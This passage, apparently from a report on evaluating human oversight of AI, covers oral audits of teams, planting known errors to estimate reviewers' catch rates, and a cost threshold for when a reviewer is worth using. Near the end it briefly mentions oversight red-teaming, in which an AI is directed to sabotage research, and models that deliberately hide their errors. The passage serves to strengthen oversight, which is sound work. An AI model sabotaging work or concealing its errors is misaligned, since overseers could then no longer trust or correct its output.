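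Bodkin and colleagues intend this result because they want the grade to reflect understanding alone, partly so that teams have no reason to hide their mistakes. For oversight, though, it matters that the engineer didn't see the flaw until someone else asked about it. Crowd workers in the experiment by Mozannar and colleagues also failed to apply what they knew when they didn't follow their own correct rules for trusting the AI.

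An oral examination can also underrate people. A dermatologist may recognise a melanoma because it resembles hundreds of earlier ones, but may struggle to say which features identified it. Audits seem better suited to code and experiments, where people made decisions they should be able to justify, than to work that depends on trained perception.

Nobody has yet piloted the audits. Bodkin and colleagues propose a pilot of at least 22 audits over about three months, which would take roughly 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of the company's. It would measure whether auditors agree on at least 90% of their ratings, but not whether teams with better grades miss fewer errors. If the auditors found few gaps, nobody could tell whether the staff understood their work well or the audits were too weak to reveal the gaps. Giving the same teams work with known errors would help to show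 which explanation is right.

### Planting known errors

An institution can measure error-catching more directly by putting answers it knows to be wrong into a reviewer's ordinary work. Airport security already does something similar with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags and records whether the screener notices. The share of planted errors that a reviewer accepts estimates w, the acceptance rate for wrong answers. The test also needs answers known to be right, to estimate r, the acceptance rate for right answers.

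With both rates, an institution can calculate a minimum for a particular job. Suppose that rejecting an answer triggers a reliable second check costing k, and that an error nobody catches costs L. The institution could skip the reviewer and check every answer. Ignoring the cost of the reviewer's own time, having a reviewer is cheaper only if

r / w > [(1 − p) / p] × [(L − k) / k]

where p is the AI's accuracy. In an invented example, the AI is 95% accurate, an error costs $5,000 and a check costs $50. Both reviewers in the table accept 96% of right answers.

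| Policy | Errors missed per 1,000 answers | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 50 | $250,000 |
| Reviewer who catches 80% of errors | 10 | $53,900 |
| Check everything | 0 | $50,000 |
| Reviewer who catches 90% of errors | 5 | $29,150 |

A reviewer has to catch about 82% of errors to be worth using here. The institution would do better to check every answer than to rely on a reviewer who catches 80%, even though that reviewer looks skilled and saves a great deal compared with accepting everything. The minimum depends on the AI's accuracy and the costs, so an institution should recalculate it whenever it replaces the AI. Where no reliable second check exists, the reviewer overrules the AI directly and has to meet the stricter condition. If the AI is 95% accurate, a reviewer who catches 80% of its errors then improves on it only if they reject fewer than 4.2% of its right answers.

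Measuring one person's rates takes many cases. A reviewer who catches eight of ten planted errors could have a true rate anywhere from 49% to 94% (95% confidence interval). It takes about 100 planted errors to show that someone who catches 90% is above the 82% minimum. The experiments on wrong advice also used planted errors, but they were designed to compare groups, and many gave each person only a few. In the chest X-ray experiment, each physician saw two pieces of wrong advice, so someone who catches half of all errors has a one in four chance of catching both.

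If one case in 50 contains a planted error, a reviewer has to work through 5,000 cases to see 100 planted errors. The institution could plant errors more often, but reviewers who expect errors may be more careful than in normal work. The institution also has to remove every planted error that a reviewer accepts before the error affects a patient or a product.

The most serious weakness is that planted errors may be unlike real ones. People can only plant the kinds of errors they think of, and swapping in a random wrong diagnosis may produce a mistake no good AI would make. Real errors can be harder to spot, as with the half-true warning signs in the dermatology explanations. Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of planted errors, but only 60% of the AI's real errors resemble them, and the reviewer catches 20% of the rest. The reviewer then catches 56% of real errors overall, well below the minimum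 in the example.

Using the AI's own past mistakes makes the test more realistic, but an institution can collect only the mistakes that somebody noticed. An AI can also be told to produce realistic errors. Bodkin and colleagues describe a proposal by Chan and colleagues called oversight red-teaming, which tests whether a company's oversight would catch an AI directed to sabotage its research. The proposal concentrates on automated oversight, but human reviewers could take the same test. The test would be particularly useful for preparing them for a model that deliberately hides its errors, because accidental errors give little practice with that.

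Planted errors can still test reviewers when the AI is more competent than all of them. An examiner can take a computer-verified proof, put an error in one step and ask reviewers to find it, even if nobody involved could have written the proof. To test boundary awareness, an examiner can remove a crucial test result from a patient's file and see whether the reviewer stops to ask for it.

An institution can also test whether its planted errors are realistic if it has an independent check, such as a biopsy. It can run the check on a random sample of the AI's answers, including those reviewers accepted, and calculate what share of the real errors reviewers caught. If reviewers catch 80% of planted errors but only half of the real ones, the planted errors are too easy.
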